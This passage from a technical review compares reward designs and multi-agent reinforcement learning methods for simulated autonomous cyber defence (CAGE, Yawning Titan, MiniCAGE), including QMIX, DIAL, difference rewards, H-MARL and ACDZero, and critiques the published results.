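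The method seems to be untested for defending agents, and Mujtaba and colleagues list learning from human feedback as future work. Deciding what to show the judges is difficult. If they see only the alerts, they may approve of a quiet episode in which red stole data unnoticed. The simulator's record of where red was would let them judge the outcome properly, but they may then blame the agent for missing an intruder it could not have detected. Rare disasters would be missing from most randomly chosen pairs, so the designer would have to add them deliberately. Judges may also disagree, since the person responsible for keeping a service running may object to an interruption that the security team considers minor.

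## Comparing rewards by experiment

A designer with two candidate rewards can train agents on each and see which agents defend better. The agents can't be compared by the reward they collect, because each reward has its own scale. An agent that earns 1 point for each clean step can collect 100 points in 100 steps, while one that loses 1 point for each compromised host can never score above zero.

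Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, report a more extreme case. Some of their agents lost a point only when red held every host. When red moved first, these agents averaged 0.0 points per episode, the best possible score, although red held about nine hosts at a time.

The same group had earlier scored every agent with one common reward. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* retrained the winning CAGE 2 defender on altered rewards and recorded what the original reward would have given for the same behaviour. The table shows average totals over 100 steps, from 15 training runs per reward.

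| Change to the training reward | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All penalties divided by 10 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| All penalties multiplied by 10 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| All except the 0.1-point penalty multiplied by 10 | −15.7 | −42.2 |
| 0.1 points for each step without a penalty | −15.5 | −17.0 |
| 1 point for each step without a penalty | −15.8 | −17.2 |
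| Bonus for reaching states the agent predicts badly | −18.1 | −19.0 |

Dividing every penalty by ten does not change which policy is best, but agents trained with the smaller penalties lost more than twice as much against the exploring attacker. An experiment that compares two rewards may therefore be measuring how well the learning algorithm handles the size of the rewards.

A common reward also favours the priorities built into it. If a designer thinks the CAGE 2 penalty for a compromised laptop is too small, scoring the new agents with the CAGE 2 reward will penalise their extra care. Measuring events directly avoids some of this problem. Mukherjee and colleagues, for example, measured the time to red's first Impact.

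### Compromises hidden within a time step

Bates and colleagues count compromised hosts, and they noticed that simulators usually count them at the wrong moment. In a typical step, red acts, blue acts, and the simulator then calculates the reward and blue's next observation from the resulting state. If red holds two hosts and takes a third, and blue then restores one, the simulator reports two compromised hosts, although there were three before blue acted.

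Their ground truth score for step t uses the larger of the two counts:

Score(t) = max(hosts compromised during the step, hosts compromised at its end)

In the example this is max(3, 2) = 3. They average the score over all steps, and lower is better.

Suppose one defender keeps red out, while another lets red take a host at every step and then cleans it. Both finish every step with a clean network, so a reward based on the network's state at the end of the step cannot distinguish them. The ground truth score is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The difference could matter a great deal on a real network, where an intruder may need only a moment to copy a password.

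The score does not depend on the reward used in training, but it still reflects a judgement about what matters. A laptop counts as much as the operational server, and neither Restore nor Impact counts. Calculating the score also requires the simulator's record of every compromise, which a live network lacks.

### Five rewards in two simulators

Bates and colleagues compared five rewards, two dense and three sparse. The names "positive" and "negative" refer to the outcome that triggers the reward.

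| Reward | Yawning Titan, per step | MiniCAGE, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no host is compromised | +1 if no host is compromised and red is confined to the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every host is compromised | −1 if red uses Impact on the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised host | Not used |
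| Complex dense negative | −1 per compromised host, −0.5 for a restore, −0.25 for a decoy, −0.1 for doing nothing | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

The Yawning Titan experiments use networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 hosts arranged in a line. Red enters at a fixed host and attacks in 90 per cent of steps, always successfully. Blue can scan the network, restore a host or, in the extended version, place a decoy. Blue's observation includes which hosts are compromised at the end of each step.

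They tested three orders of play: red first, blue first, and one that alternates between the two, with the starting order chosen at random. When the order alternates, red sometimes moves twice before blue can respond. For every setting, they trained 25 agents from scratch and tested each for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The project took about 1,478 processor-days.

Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) report in *CybORG++* that MiniCAGE, a rebuild of CAGE 2, runs almost 1,000 times faster than the original when it simulates many networks in parallel. They also list faults in the original, including exploits that did not reliably trigger a penalty and compromises that never appeared in blue's observation. To check the rebuild, they ran six pairs of scripted attackers and defenders in both simulators, and the average rewards matched closely. Red still has a permanent foothold on one user machine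 in MiniCAGE, so "no host compromised" presumably excludes that machine.

### The large gap in Yawning Titan

The table shows ground truth scores averaged over all network sizes and orders of play, with decoys available. PPO is the main learning algorithm. The second algorithm, DQN, learns to estimate the value of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate.

| Reward | PPO | PPO, worst 5% | DQN |
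|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.12 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.48 |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 6.52 | 5.44 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 6.60 | 3.80 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 5.98 |

The middle column shows the conditional value at risk, which here is the average of the worst 5 per cent of results. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) applied this measure from finance to learned agents.

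With PPO, the sparse positive-negative reward had no advantage over the complex dense one on two hosts (0.92 against 0.85), but on 20 hosts it scored 0.69 against 8.46. The published score of 8.73 for the complex dense reward on the five-host network must be wrong, because red cannot hold more than five hosts there. The overall average of 6.21 fits a value of about 1.65, so the mistake probably does not affect the main comparison.

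The dense rewards' poor results are surprising because a good policy is easy to describe. When red moves first, the best possible score is 0.9, since red takes one host in 90 per cent of steps before blue can react. Agents trained on the sparse positive and positive-negative rewards reached this score in all 25 runs, even with 50 hosts, by restoring a host at every step. This policy is also the best one under the plain dense reward, because every step ends with no hosts compromised and so no penalty, but none of the 25 agents trained on that reward with 50 hosts and decoys found it.

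Bates and colleagues argue that dense rewards bias agents towards worse solutions. But in this setting, the plain dense reward favoured the right solution and the agents failed to learn it. The size of the rewards may be one reason, since with 50 hosts the dense reward can reach −50 per step, while the sparse rewards stay between −1 and +1.

Follow-up experiments by Bates and colleagues make this plausible. PPO trains one network to choose actions and another to predict future reward, and the standard software limits the combined size of their updates. Large prediction errors can use up most of that limit and leave little for improving the network that chooses actions. Bates and colleagues found this problem when they added constants to the sparse positive reward.

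Another experiment tested whether the sparse rewards succeeded because they used positive numbers. On ten hosts, with red first and decoys available, a version of the sparse reward that gives 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise still scored 0.90. A dense reward of +1 per clean host scored 1.64, close to the 1.82 of the dense negative reward. The sign of the reward therefore explains little of the difference. But the positive dense reward has numbers as large as the negative one, so this test doesn't separate the effect of density from that of size. Dividing the dense reward by the number of hosts would have separated them. DQN also learned better from the sparse rewards, and it has no separate policy network competing for updates, so that competition cannot be the whole explanation.

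The score also does not penalize constant restoring, which on a real network could keep a machine permanently out of service. A rule that restores the entry host at every step would presumably also score 0.9, however many hosts are lined up behind it. The 50-host result shows that training found a simple rule among many possible actions, but it shows little about defending 50 machines.

### When the order of play changes

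The scores for 50 hosts show how much depends on who moves first. These agents trained with PPO and could use decoys.

| Reward | Red first | Blue first | Random order | Best run, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 0.90 | 1.36 | 26.98 | 0.94 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 0.90 | 0.81 | 18.04 | 0.94 |
| Complex dense negative | 10.05 | 6.71 | 31.44 | 27.34 |
| Dense negative | 12.53 | 8.42 | 32.39 | 27.67 |
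| Sparse negative | 22.84 | 24.33 | 33.10 | 27.00 |

If blue moves first, a decoy can stop the attack before it succeeds, and the best possible score is zero. Across all network sizes, agents trained on the sparse positive reward placed a decoy in 99 per cent of these steps. When the order is random, neither constantly restoring nor constantly placing decoys is enough, and most agents lost a large part of the network.

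The best runs show that a good policy existed but that PPO usually missed it. DQN found it far more often. In the random order, averaged over all network sizes, DQN agents scored 1.42 with the sparse positive reward and 1.23 with the positive-negative one, compared with 6.91 and 4.50 for PPO. Agents trained with the dense rewards still scored above 8 with either algorithm. Bates and colleagues recommend random order as the default for testing because real attackers do not take turns.

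A sparse reward can also lose to a dense one. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *Less is more?*, introduced an earlier form of the ground truth score and compared three of the rewards in Yawning Titan, with two fixed orders of play. When blue moved first and had no decoys, the dense negative reward won on the larger networks:

| Hosts | Sparse positive | Dense negative |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
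| 10 | 3.91 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 6.98 | 2.88 |
| 50 | 12.68 | 8.30 |

Red has the last move in these steps, so the network can end a step clean only when red does nothing, which happens 10 per cent of the time. Even a perfect defender would earn the sparse reward in only about one step in ten, and an untrained one would hardly ever earn it. The 2026 paper contains the same figures with the sign reversed, so the two papers are not independent evidence that the sparse reward succeeded elsewhere.

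The sparse positive reward did better in a later test on ten hosts, after Bates and colleagues gave PPO separate limits for its two networks and tuned some settings. It reached the best possible score of 0.90 in all 25 runs, where it had previously averaged 3.91. They do not report results for the dense reward with the same changes. Changing the training software had more effect here than choosing between the two rewards.

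### The small gap in MiniCAGE

In MiniCAGE, Bates and colleagues used only the attacker that heads directly for the operational server. The table shows PPO results, and the rows below the first two are average counts per 100-step episode.

| | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Sparse negative | Standard CAGE 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth score | 1.29 | 1.35 | 2.77 | 1.41 |
| Score, worst 5% | 3.11 | 2.93 | 3.64 | 2.02 |
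| Impacts on the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 4.93 | 0.03 |
| Times red gained root on the operational server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 11.55 | 8.12 |
| Times red gained root on enterprise servers | 1.31 | 2.72 | 2.25 | 21.80 |
| Times red gained root on user machines | 20.64 | 22.16 | 1.07 | 4.20 |
| Restores | 66.3 | 75.2 | 28.6 | 85.6 |
| Restores of user machines | 62.9 | 62.9 | 6.7 | 16.3 |

Agents trained with the sparse positive reward scored 1.29 hosts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.24 to 1.34), against 1.41 (1.31 to 1.51) for those trained with the standard reward. Lower scores are better, and the intervals overlap slightly. Red's permanent foothold probably accounts for about 1 host in each score, so the sparse agents would have allowed Red about 0.29 further hosts and the standard agents about 0.41. The gap was similar with DQN, at 1.48 for the sparse reward and 1.57 for the standard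 one.

The two rewards produced different styles of defence. Agents with the standard reward mostly left the user machines alone and restored enterprise servers 57 times per episode, as that reward encourages. Agents with the sparse positive reward fought red among the user machines, where red made more than nine in ten of its gains in access. They also restored less often, although nothing in their reward discouraged it. Their 66 restores in 100 steps were still a lot.

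Many security teams would prefer to keep an intruder among the laptops, but the factory depends on the operational server. Red disrupted that server about once in four episodes under the sparse positive reward and once in 33 under the standard one. Over 100 steps, the sparse reward led to 12 fewer host-steps of compromise (0.12 × 100) but 0.25 more Impacts. If all hosts matter equally, the sparse reward is the better choice only if one Impact does less harm than 48 host-steps of compromise. An organisation that cares more about servers than laptops would accept a higher figure, and one whose factory must not stop would accept a much lower one.

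Bates and colleagues also scored the agents with the original CAGE 2 reward. The sparse positive agents averaged −1.37 per step and the standard agents −0.99, but the sparse agents had the better median, at −0.97 against −1.09. The paper attributes the sparse agents' poor average to occasional Impacts. That is hard to reconcile with its count of 0.28 Impacts per episode, which would lower the reward by only 2.8 points per episode, or about 0.03 per step, while the sparse agents' average is 0.40 below their median. Either something else went wrong in the bad episodes or the two sets of figures come from different tests.

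As with the Impacts, the sparse positive agents did worse than the standard agents on the worst 5 per cent of results, at 3.11 against 2.02. Their training was also less repeatable, with the paper's measure of the spread between training runs at 0.46 for the sparse positive reward and 0.31 for the standard one. In Yawning Titan, by contrast, the sparse reward had the smaller spread. The paper's measure of fluctuations during training was better for sparse rewards in both simulators. However, the paper calculates this measure from each agent's own reward, so rewards with larger numbers tend to look less stable.

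*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* states in its plain-language summary for the ICML conference that the advantage of sparse rewards grows with the "size and realism of the environment". The Yawning Titan results support the claim about size, but the advantage nearly disappeared in MiniCAGE, the more realistic simulator. Results against CAGE 2's exploring attacker would also be useful, because two of the altered rewards in the 2023 study looked harmless until the agents faced that attacker.

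### Why a sparse reward can be enough

Sparse rewards usually make learning slow, but in these simulators the defender starts at or near its goal because each episode begins with a clean or nearly clean network. The defender can earn the sparse positive reward right away and has to learn how to keep it. The reward is sparse because few states qualify for it, but a good defender earns it at almost every step.

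The sparse negative reward has the opposite problem, because total compromise becomes rarer as the defender improves, leaving the agent with less information about how to improve further. In Yawning Titan the reward was also poorly chosen, since an agent that saved one host out of 50 scored the same as one that saved them all. In MiniCAGE, penalising only Impacts was a reasonable choice, but agents trained this way suffered more Impacts than any others.

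Bates and colleagues acknowledge that starting near the goal helps, and do not claim that sparse rewards are better everywhere. A defender that takes over during an intrusion would lack this advantage. Suppose red already holds 20 hosts in Yawning Titan. If blue restores one host per step and red retakes 0.9 on average, blue gains a net 0.1 hosts per step and needs about 200 steps to clean the network, but an episode lasts only 100. Nearly every policy would then earn nothing from a sparse positive reward, so the agent could not tell a good attempt from a bad one. A dense reward would still improve with each host blue recovered.

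A designer could begin with clean networks and add compromised hosts as the agent improves, or train with a denser reward before returning to the sparse one. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* suggests something close to the second approach as future work.

All of these experiments used a single blue agent. Bates and colleagues note that work on CAGE 4 has kept the default dense reward, so the effect of a sparse reward on a team is unknown. A team could find it much harder to learn from a sparse reward that it earns only when the whole network is clean. If five agents each keep their own part clean in 90 per cent of steps, independently of one another, the whole network is clean in 59 per cent. At the start of training, when each might manage 20 per cent, the team would earn the reward in about three of every 10,000 steps.

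## Dividing the work, the information and the credit among several agents

Splitting a defence among five agents makes a shared reward harder to earn and learn from, so a team needs some advantage that makes up for this.

### What a team gains and what it costs

Dividing the work helps mainly by giving each agent a smaller problem to learn. Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues, in *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, count more than 80 actions for a CAGE 4 agent with one zone and more than 200 for the headquarters agent. A single agent in charge of all seven zones would have 578 inputs, compared with 92 or 210 for each separate agent, and about eight billion combinations of five actions. It could avoid listing every combination by scoring each zone's actions separately, which would require only about 520 scores.

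Agents that work close to the machines they defend also reduce network traffic. Contractor, Li and Al Mallah (2025), in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, point out that operations centres often limit how much data human defenders may request, because the requests could overwhelm the network. A local agent can act without first sending its logs elsewhere, even when links are down. Wiebe, Al Mallah and Li (2023), in *Learning Cyber Defence Tactics from Scratch with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that an intruder who takes over one agent learns only what that agent observes.

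The costs appear mostly in training. Each agent learns how to act alongside colleagues who are still changing their own behaviour, so a habit that worked yesterday may fail today although the network is the same. Learning agents also try random actions, and the chance that at least one of them does so grows with the size of the team. If each of n agents tries a random action in a fraction ε of steps, Mavroudis and colleagues give the chance as

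1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If each of five agents independently departs from its normal behaviour on 5 per cent of steps, at least one does so on about 23 per cent of steps. Much of what an agent learns therefore comes from steps in which another agent did something it would not normally do.

This can lead a team to settle on a poor plan. Suppose red can move between two zones by two routes, and a different agent controls each route. If both agents close their routes, they trap red, but if only one does, users lose a connection and red takes the other route.

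| Team reward | B closes | B leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A closes | +10 | −5 |
| A leaves open | −5 | 0 |

Early in training, B tries actions at random and closes its route one time in five. A then averages 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−5) = −2 points if it closes its own route, and 0.2 × (−5) = −1 if it leaves it open. A learns to leave its route open, and B likewise. Once neither ever closes, an agent that closes its route alone always loses 5 points, so the team never finds the plan worth 10. Mavroudis and colleagues call this relative overgeneralisation. One remedy is to make agents optimistic, so that they learn quickly from good results and slowly from bad ones. However, in a network with random alerts and a random attacker, optimistic agents may mistake luck for a good plan.

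### Learning apart or learning together

The simplest way to train a team is to let each agent learn as if it were alone. In independent Q-learning, agent i keeps an estimate Qᵢ(o, a) of the return it can expect after observation o and action a. After each step it moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus the best estimate for its next observation o′:

Qᵢ(o, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(o, a) + α [r + γ max Qᵢ(o′, a′)]

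The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The whole team shares the reward r, but nothing in the formula refers to the other agents. Independent PPO applies the same idea to PPO, the algorithm that most CAGE defenders use.

Agents with identical inputs and actions can share a single policy, which then has several times as many examples to learn from. Mavroudis and colleagues suggest adding each agent's identity number to its input so that the agents can still behave differently. TERLA, the CAGE 4 defender described earlier, did best with a shared policy.

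Another approach is centralised training with decentralised execution. A central learner uses information from every agent during training, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations. Sharing information is easy in a simulator, where it is already in one place. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), for example, gives all of this information to the critic, the network that predicts future reward. The agents no longer need the critic once training ends.

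QMIX instead combines the agents' own estimates into one estimate for the team:

Q_total = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s), with ∂Q_total / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

The function f is a small neural network, the mixing network, whose weights depend on the state s and are never negative. Training compares Q_total with the team's reward and passes the error back through the mixing network to each agent's estimate. The condition on the right means that a higher estimate for one agent never lowers Q_total. So if every agent picks the action it rates highest, the team picks the combination that QMIX rates highest, and the agents can act without the mixing network.

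The two-route example breaks this condition. If A's value for closing is at least as high as its value for leaving open, QMIX must assign "only A closes" at least as high a value as "both leave open", but the true values are −5 and 0. If A's value for closing is lower, QMIX cannot assign "both close" a higher value than "only B closes", but the true values are 10 and −5. QMIX therefore cannot represent this table with any choice of weights. It is least suitable when an action helps only if another agent takes a matching one.

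### The two methods compared

In 2023, Wiebe and colleagues compared independent Q-learning with QMIX on a network of nine simulated hosts. One blue agent defended five user machines and the other defended four operational machines. At each step, the team lost 0.1 points for a compromised user machine, 1 for an operational machine and 10 for the main server. The attacker spread the same way in every test but had one of three aims: to spy on hosts, alter their files, or slow them down with malware. In half of the tests, the blue agents could also set up decoys.

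The researchers trained each team five times for two million steps. They also wrote a simple defender by hand, which received an exact signal from the simulator when a malicious process started and mostly responded by restoring the host. The table shows average scores, with standard deviations for the learned teams.

| Attacker's aim | Independent | QMIX | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying | −26.2 ± 5.5 | −23.0 ± 2.5 | −66.0 |
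| Altering files | −24.4 ± 5.4 | −16.8 ± 2.7 | −33.0 |
| Slowing hosts | −15.9 ± 3.8 | −17.5 ± 4.7 | −23.1 |
| Spying, with decoys | −19.8 ± 4.2 | −25.1 ± 7.1 | −67.6 |
| Altering files, with decoys | −18.2 ± 3.9 | −16.8 ± 3.5 | −31.9 |
| Slowing hosts, with decoys | −14.5 ± 3.0 | −11.6 ± 2.8 | −21.4 |

On average, QMIX was 11.2 per cent better without decoys and 0.2 per cent better with them. With decoys, the individual results ranged from 27 per cent worse to 20 per cent better. Each team had five training runs, so most of the differences could be chance. The clearest difference is QMIX's lead against the file-altering attacker in the runs where blue had no decoys.

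Wiebe and colleagues attribute the similar results to the design of the game, which does not require the agents to coordinate. Each agent could do its own job well without knowing what the other was doing. Both methods easily beat the hand-written defender, but that was a weak baseline. It needed one turn to detect an intrusion and another to restore the host, so red could stay ahead of it by moving to another host.

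In CAGE 4, central training has not clearly helped. Rigoni and colleagues trained teams with several methods, five times each, and found that independent PPO finished slightly ahead of MAPPO. QMIX learned poorly, although a better way of choosing exploratory actions helped a little. The comparison may favour independent PPO, because the researchers tuned the learning rate and discount factor on that method. A full search would have been slow, since each training run took about 30 hours on their laptop processor.

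Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, found a larger difference in the same direction. Their agents with a central critic did better than independent agents during training but worse in the final test, scoring −246 against −180. The critic had used the simulator's true state, so it may have steered the agents towards actions that make sense only with information they lack when acting alone.

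### What the agents can tell each other

CAGE 4 agents can exchange 8-bit messages, and the designer decides what each of the 256 possible messages means. Four bits could identify one of 16 hosts in a zone, for example, and the other four could describe the threat.

Rigoni and colleagues tested three message formats. An agent could announce its next action, report with two bits whether it had seen malicious activity, or send two counts of up to 15, one for suspicious processes and one for suspicious events. The announcements and the counts helped early in training, but agents that didn't communicate caught up. The two-bit reports made the results worse. Only the announced action could identify a host, and only indirectly, so the receiver often learned that a neighbour had detected something suspicious but not on which host.

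Agents can also learn their own code for communicating. Contractor and colleagues used differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), in which each agent's network produces both an action and a message. During training, the message is a real number, so the learning algorithm can calculate how a slightly larger or smaller value would have changed the receiver's error and adjust the sender accordingly. After training, the agent rounds its message to 0 or 1.

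They tested this in CybORG, on networks they designed with three subnets and one blue agent in each subnet. The blue agents' monitoring detected 95 per cent of red's activity in some games and 50 per cent in others. They compared the results with those of QMIX, whose agents cannot send messages.

| Game | DIAL | QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 95% detection | −4.9 | −4.2 |
| Small network, 50% detection | −8.2 | −7.3 |
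| Same, Analyse unlocked by messages | −6.4 | −7.1 |
| Same, with Block added | −3.6 | −7.8 |
| Same, with ordinary users | −18.4 | −32.7 |
| Large network, 50% detection, with Block | −26.4 | −43.4 |

Messages alone did not help in the first two games. DIAL moved ahead only when the researchers required an agent to detect a threat or receive a message before using Analyse on a host. QMIX agents never receive messages, so under this rule they could use Analyse only after detecting a threat themselves. DIAL's lead may therefore come partly from having Analyse available at the right time, rather than from better information. A version of DIAL with the message fixed at 1 would help separate these explanations, since its agents could always use Analyse but would learn nothing from each other.

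Still, the agents learned to use the single bit to warn of port scans in other subnets, and longer messages brought no improvement. Contractor and colleagues also credit DIAL with avoiding the overhead of collecting the global state. This advantage is small if training happens in a simulator, because QMIX needs the global state only for training.

Hicks and colleagues' drones in the third CAGE challenge benefited from messages. Each drone has to find out which of its neighbours red has taken over, whereas a CAGE 4 agent can do much of its work with alerts from its own zone. Messages are probably most useful when a neighbour has information that an agent needs for its next action.

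Messages between agents can also arrive too late. In *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, Cheah, Stone and colleagues designed a defence for a convoy of military vehicles against an attacker who sends false GPS positions to divert the lead vehicle. One agent has to block the false positions, and another then has to reset the navigation unit, which would otherwise reject the correct positions as errors. If agents of equal rank exchanged messages, each would learn what the others were doing one time step late and might already have made a bad choice. They would also have to train as a fixed group. Cheah and colleagues therefore placed a coordinating agent above the agents that block or reset a unit, to choose between their proposals.

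### Who earned the reward

Suppose one agent restores a server just before red can use it, which earns the team 5 points. In the same step, another agent wipes a machine that users need, which loses the team 20. Both agents receive the team's total reward of −15.

The helpful agent can still learn that its action was good, but it needs many examples. If its colleague makes the same mistake half the time, the helpful agent receives an average of −5 when it restores the server (sometimes +5, sometimes −15) and −10 when it does not (sometimes 0, sometimes −20). The difference is still 5 points, but individual rewards fall 10 points above or below each average, so the agent needs about 32 examples of each choice before the difference is twice its standard error. With four colleagues who each make such mistakes independently, it needs about 128.

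A difference reward removes this noise. It compares the team's reward with what the team would have received if agent i had taken some default action dᵢ, such as Sleep:

Dᵢ = R(s, **a**) − R(s, **a** with dᵢ in place of aᵢ)

Without the first agent's restore, the team would have received −20. Without the second agent's mistake, it would have received +5. The two difference rewards are therefore

D₁ = −15 − (−20) = +5

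D₂ = −15 − 5 = −20

The term after the minus sign does not depend on agent i's action, so changing that action changes Dᵢ and the team's reward by the same amount. The agent therefore cannot raise Dᵢ in that step while lowering the team's reward.

Difference rewards do not always add up to the team's reward. Suppose two agents both block an attack that would have lost the team 20 points, and either could have stopped it alone. Removing either one changes nothing, so each receives a difference reward of 0. Mavroudis and colleagues mention Shapley values as an alternative. These average an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined the team. In this example, only the first agent to join saves the 20 points, and each agent joins first in half of the orders, so each receives 10. For a team of five, calculating Shapley values requires the reward for 32 combinations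 of agents.

Both methods depend on knowing what would have happened otherwise, but an incident on a real network happens only once. If an agent restores a server, nobody can observe what the intruder would have done with it, and the intruder's later moves depend on having lost access to it. The defenders would need a model of the attacker to estimate the alternative, and errors in that model would lead to errors in the reward.

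A simulator can rerun the episode with one action changed, but the effects may take many steps to appear. A restore at step 50 might prevent an Impact at step 80, so each alternative has to run to the end. In a 500-step CAGE 4 episode, changing each action of five agents once would take up to 2,500 alternative runs averaging about 250 steps, or roughly 625,000 extra steps. If chance events differ between the original and the rerun, the designer would need several reruns of each alternative.

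Penalising each agent only for losses in its own zones takes much less computation. Rigoni and colleagues tried this in CAGE 4 with independent PPO, and also tried a hybrid that added a share of the team's reward. Both did worse than the ordinary shared reward. Rigoni and colleagues suggest that agents with few responsibilities received too little feedback. Another possible reason is that an agent has little incentive to stop red from passing through its zone into the next one, because only its neighbour receives the resulting loss.

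The shared reward also includes losses that no agent could have prevented. Singh and colleagues estimate that the team loses about 60 points per episode to red's actions in the contractor network, where blue cannot act. This was nearly half of the total loss for their best defender.

### H-MARL: one master, several specialists

Singh and colleagues also divided the work within each of H-MARL's five agents, where a master policy chooses a type of task and sub-policies choose the exact action. The short conference version by Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2025), which has the same title, lists what each sub-policy observes and can do. Indicators of compromise are direct evidence of an intrusion, such as a malicious file.

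| Sub-policy | Observes | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Suspicious events and indicators on hosts | Analyse, DeployDecoy |
| Recover | Indicators on hosts | Remove, Restore |
| Control traffic | Subnet details and network indicators | BlockTraffic, AllowTraffic |

The master policy never has to choose among dozens of hosts, and the Recover policy does not have to deal with every weak alert.

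H-MARL also adds information to the standard CAGE 4 observation. An alert stays in the agent's input until a recovery action deals with it. Each host also has an entry that is 1 if the agent's Analyse action has found a malicious file with root access, 2 if it has found one with user access, 3 if the host has contacted a decoy, and 0 otherwise. The standard observation leaves out the results of Analyse. Singh and colleagues tested these additions one after another on agents without a hierarchy. Remembering alerts improved the score by 12 per cent, adding the file findings improved it by a further 42 per cent, and adding the decoy contacts improved it by another 11 per cent.

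The researchers first trained the sub-policies under a fixed master rule, which was to recover if there were indicators of compromise and otherwise investigate. This version is H-MARL Expert. They then froze the sub-policies and trained a master policy to choose between them, which gave H-MARL Meta. For a third version, they trained all the policies at once. All the defenders in the table had the added observations, and the researchers left the policy that controls traffic out of the main tests.

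| Defender | Default red | Stealthy red | Aggressive red | Impact-focused red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hierarchy, independent | −180 | −166 | −228 | −247 |
| No hierarchy, central critic | −246 | −218 | −256 | −333 |
| Hierarchy, all learned at once | −238 | −204 | −283 | −350 |
| H-MARL Meta | −182 | −185 | −208 | −279 |
| H-MARL Expert | −130 | −100 | −118 | −173 |

H-MARL Expert won against every attacker, and its advantage came from the rule that a person wrote rather than from the hierarchy alone. H-MARL Meta has the same structure but scored about the same as independent agents without a hierarchy. Singh and colleagues report that H-MARL Meta trained three to five times faster than those agents, but this excludes the time needed to train its sub-policies under the expert rule.

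They argue that a learned master is still useful when nobody can write a good rule. To show this, they added the traffic policy and changed the fixed rule so that the master chose traffic control at random a quarter of the time when there were no indicators on hosts. H-MARL Expert became unstable, while H-MARL Meta learned well. However, closing firewalls at random is a poor rule in a game that penalises failed connections. A rule that changed the firewall only when its settings disagreed with the communication policy would have been a harder test.

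The hierarchy helps more clearly when the attacker changes. The Recover policy worked against new attackers without more training, and the Investigate policy needed only a little. Against the stealthy attacker, a new master with adapted sub-policies scored −163, better than the −185 of H-MARL Meta trained from scratch, though scores varied a lot between episodes.

About 73 per cent of H-MARL Expert's recovery actions were on compromised machines, compared with 27 per cent for the independent agents without a hierarchy. Those agents carried out more than four times as many recovery actions. The version that learned everything at once kept the most hosts clean, at 85 per cent, and removed intruders fastest, but it had the worst reward of the four teams in this comparison and suffered the most Impacts. CAGE 4 does not penalise blue when red only holds a machine, so a cleaner network does not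 guarantee a better score.

### The CAGE 4 competition and later results

Entries with hand-written rules also did well in the competition, taking the first four places. KEEP, the best entry without them, finished fifth with a score of −193.68. The top two entries were 4.65 points apart. Rice and colleagues found that two identical policies could score up to 14.9 points apart on the same networks, so the gap is little evidence that the first entry was better than the second.

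*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports the organisers' explanation for the other learned teams' poor results. Kiely and colleagues, whose co-authors include KEEP's designers, concluded that those teams could not adapt to networks that changed in every episode. KEEP avoided this problem with its graph input. Its five agents trained independently, and four came to concentrate on enforcing firewall rules, while the fifth, which defended the largest subnet, analysed hosts more often.

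Whether learning agents outperform rule-based ones depends heavily on the quality of the rules. Learned teams beat Wiebe and colleagues' simple rule-based defender, but Hicks and colleagues' carefully designed drone defender did far better than their learning agents. In CAGE 4, the standard red agent follows a fixed set of probabilities that anyone can read in the code, so a person can write rules tailored to it. Such rules might be less effective against an attacker that changed its methods, although H-MARL's simple rule held up well against all four attackers in its tests.

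A later system, ACDZero, adds planning. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ACDZero*, combined a graph network similar to KEEP's with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out sequences of actions before choosing one. Each agent turns its observations into a compact state and imagines 16 possible futures. At each point in an imagined future, it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

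Q is the average result of the action so far, P is the policy network's estimate of how promising it is, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum covers all the actions available in that state, and c sets how much the search explores. The search therefore gives some weight to promising actions it has rarely tried. A learned model predicts the next state and reward, and the search uses the results to update Q. The policy network then learns to imitate the search, so that it can choose actions quickly without searching. With only 16 tries for more than 80 actions, the search depends heavily on the policy network's first guesses.

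ACDZero scored −150.03. Li and colleagues describe this as a 29.2 per cent improvement over KEEP, but it reduces KEEP's loss by 22.5 per cent. Dividing the difference by ACDZero's own loss gives roughly the larger figure. They did not compare ACDZero with H-MARL Expert, whose published score was already better, at −129.53. ACDZero has the better score among teams without a hand-written master rule, though small differences between scores from separate papers are unreliable.

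### A team against one central agent

None of these studies compares a team with a single central agent under equal conditions. Wiebe and colleagues did not train a single-agent defender for comparison, although their network had only nine hosts, fewer than the 13 that single agents defend in CAGE 2. QMIX and MAPPO are centralised only during training, so neither provides this comparison. ACDZero is compared only with other teams.

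Theory gives the central agent an advantage if its links are perfect. Suppose it receives everything the team observes and can take one action in each agent's area at every step. It can then copy any team by using each agent's policy for that agent's area:

π(**a** | **o**) = π₁(a₁ | o₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | oₙ)

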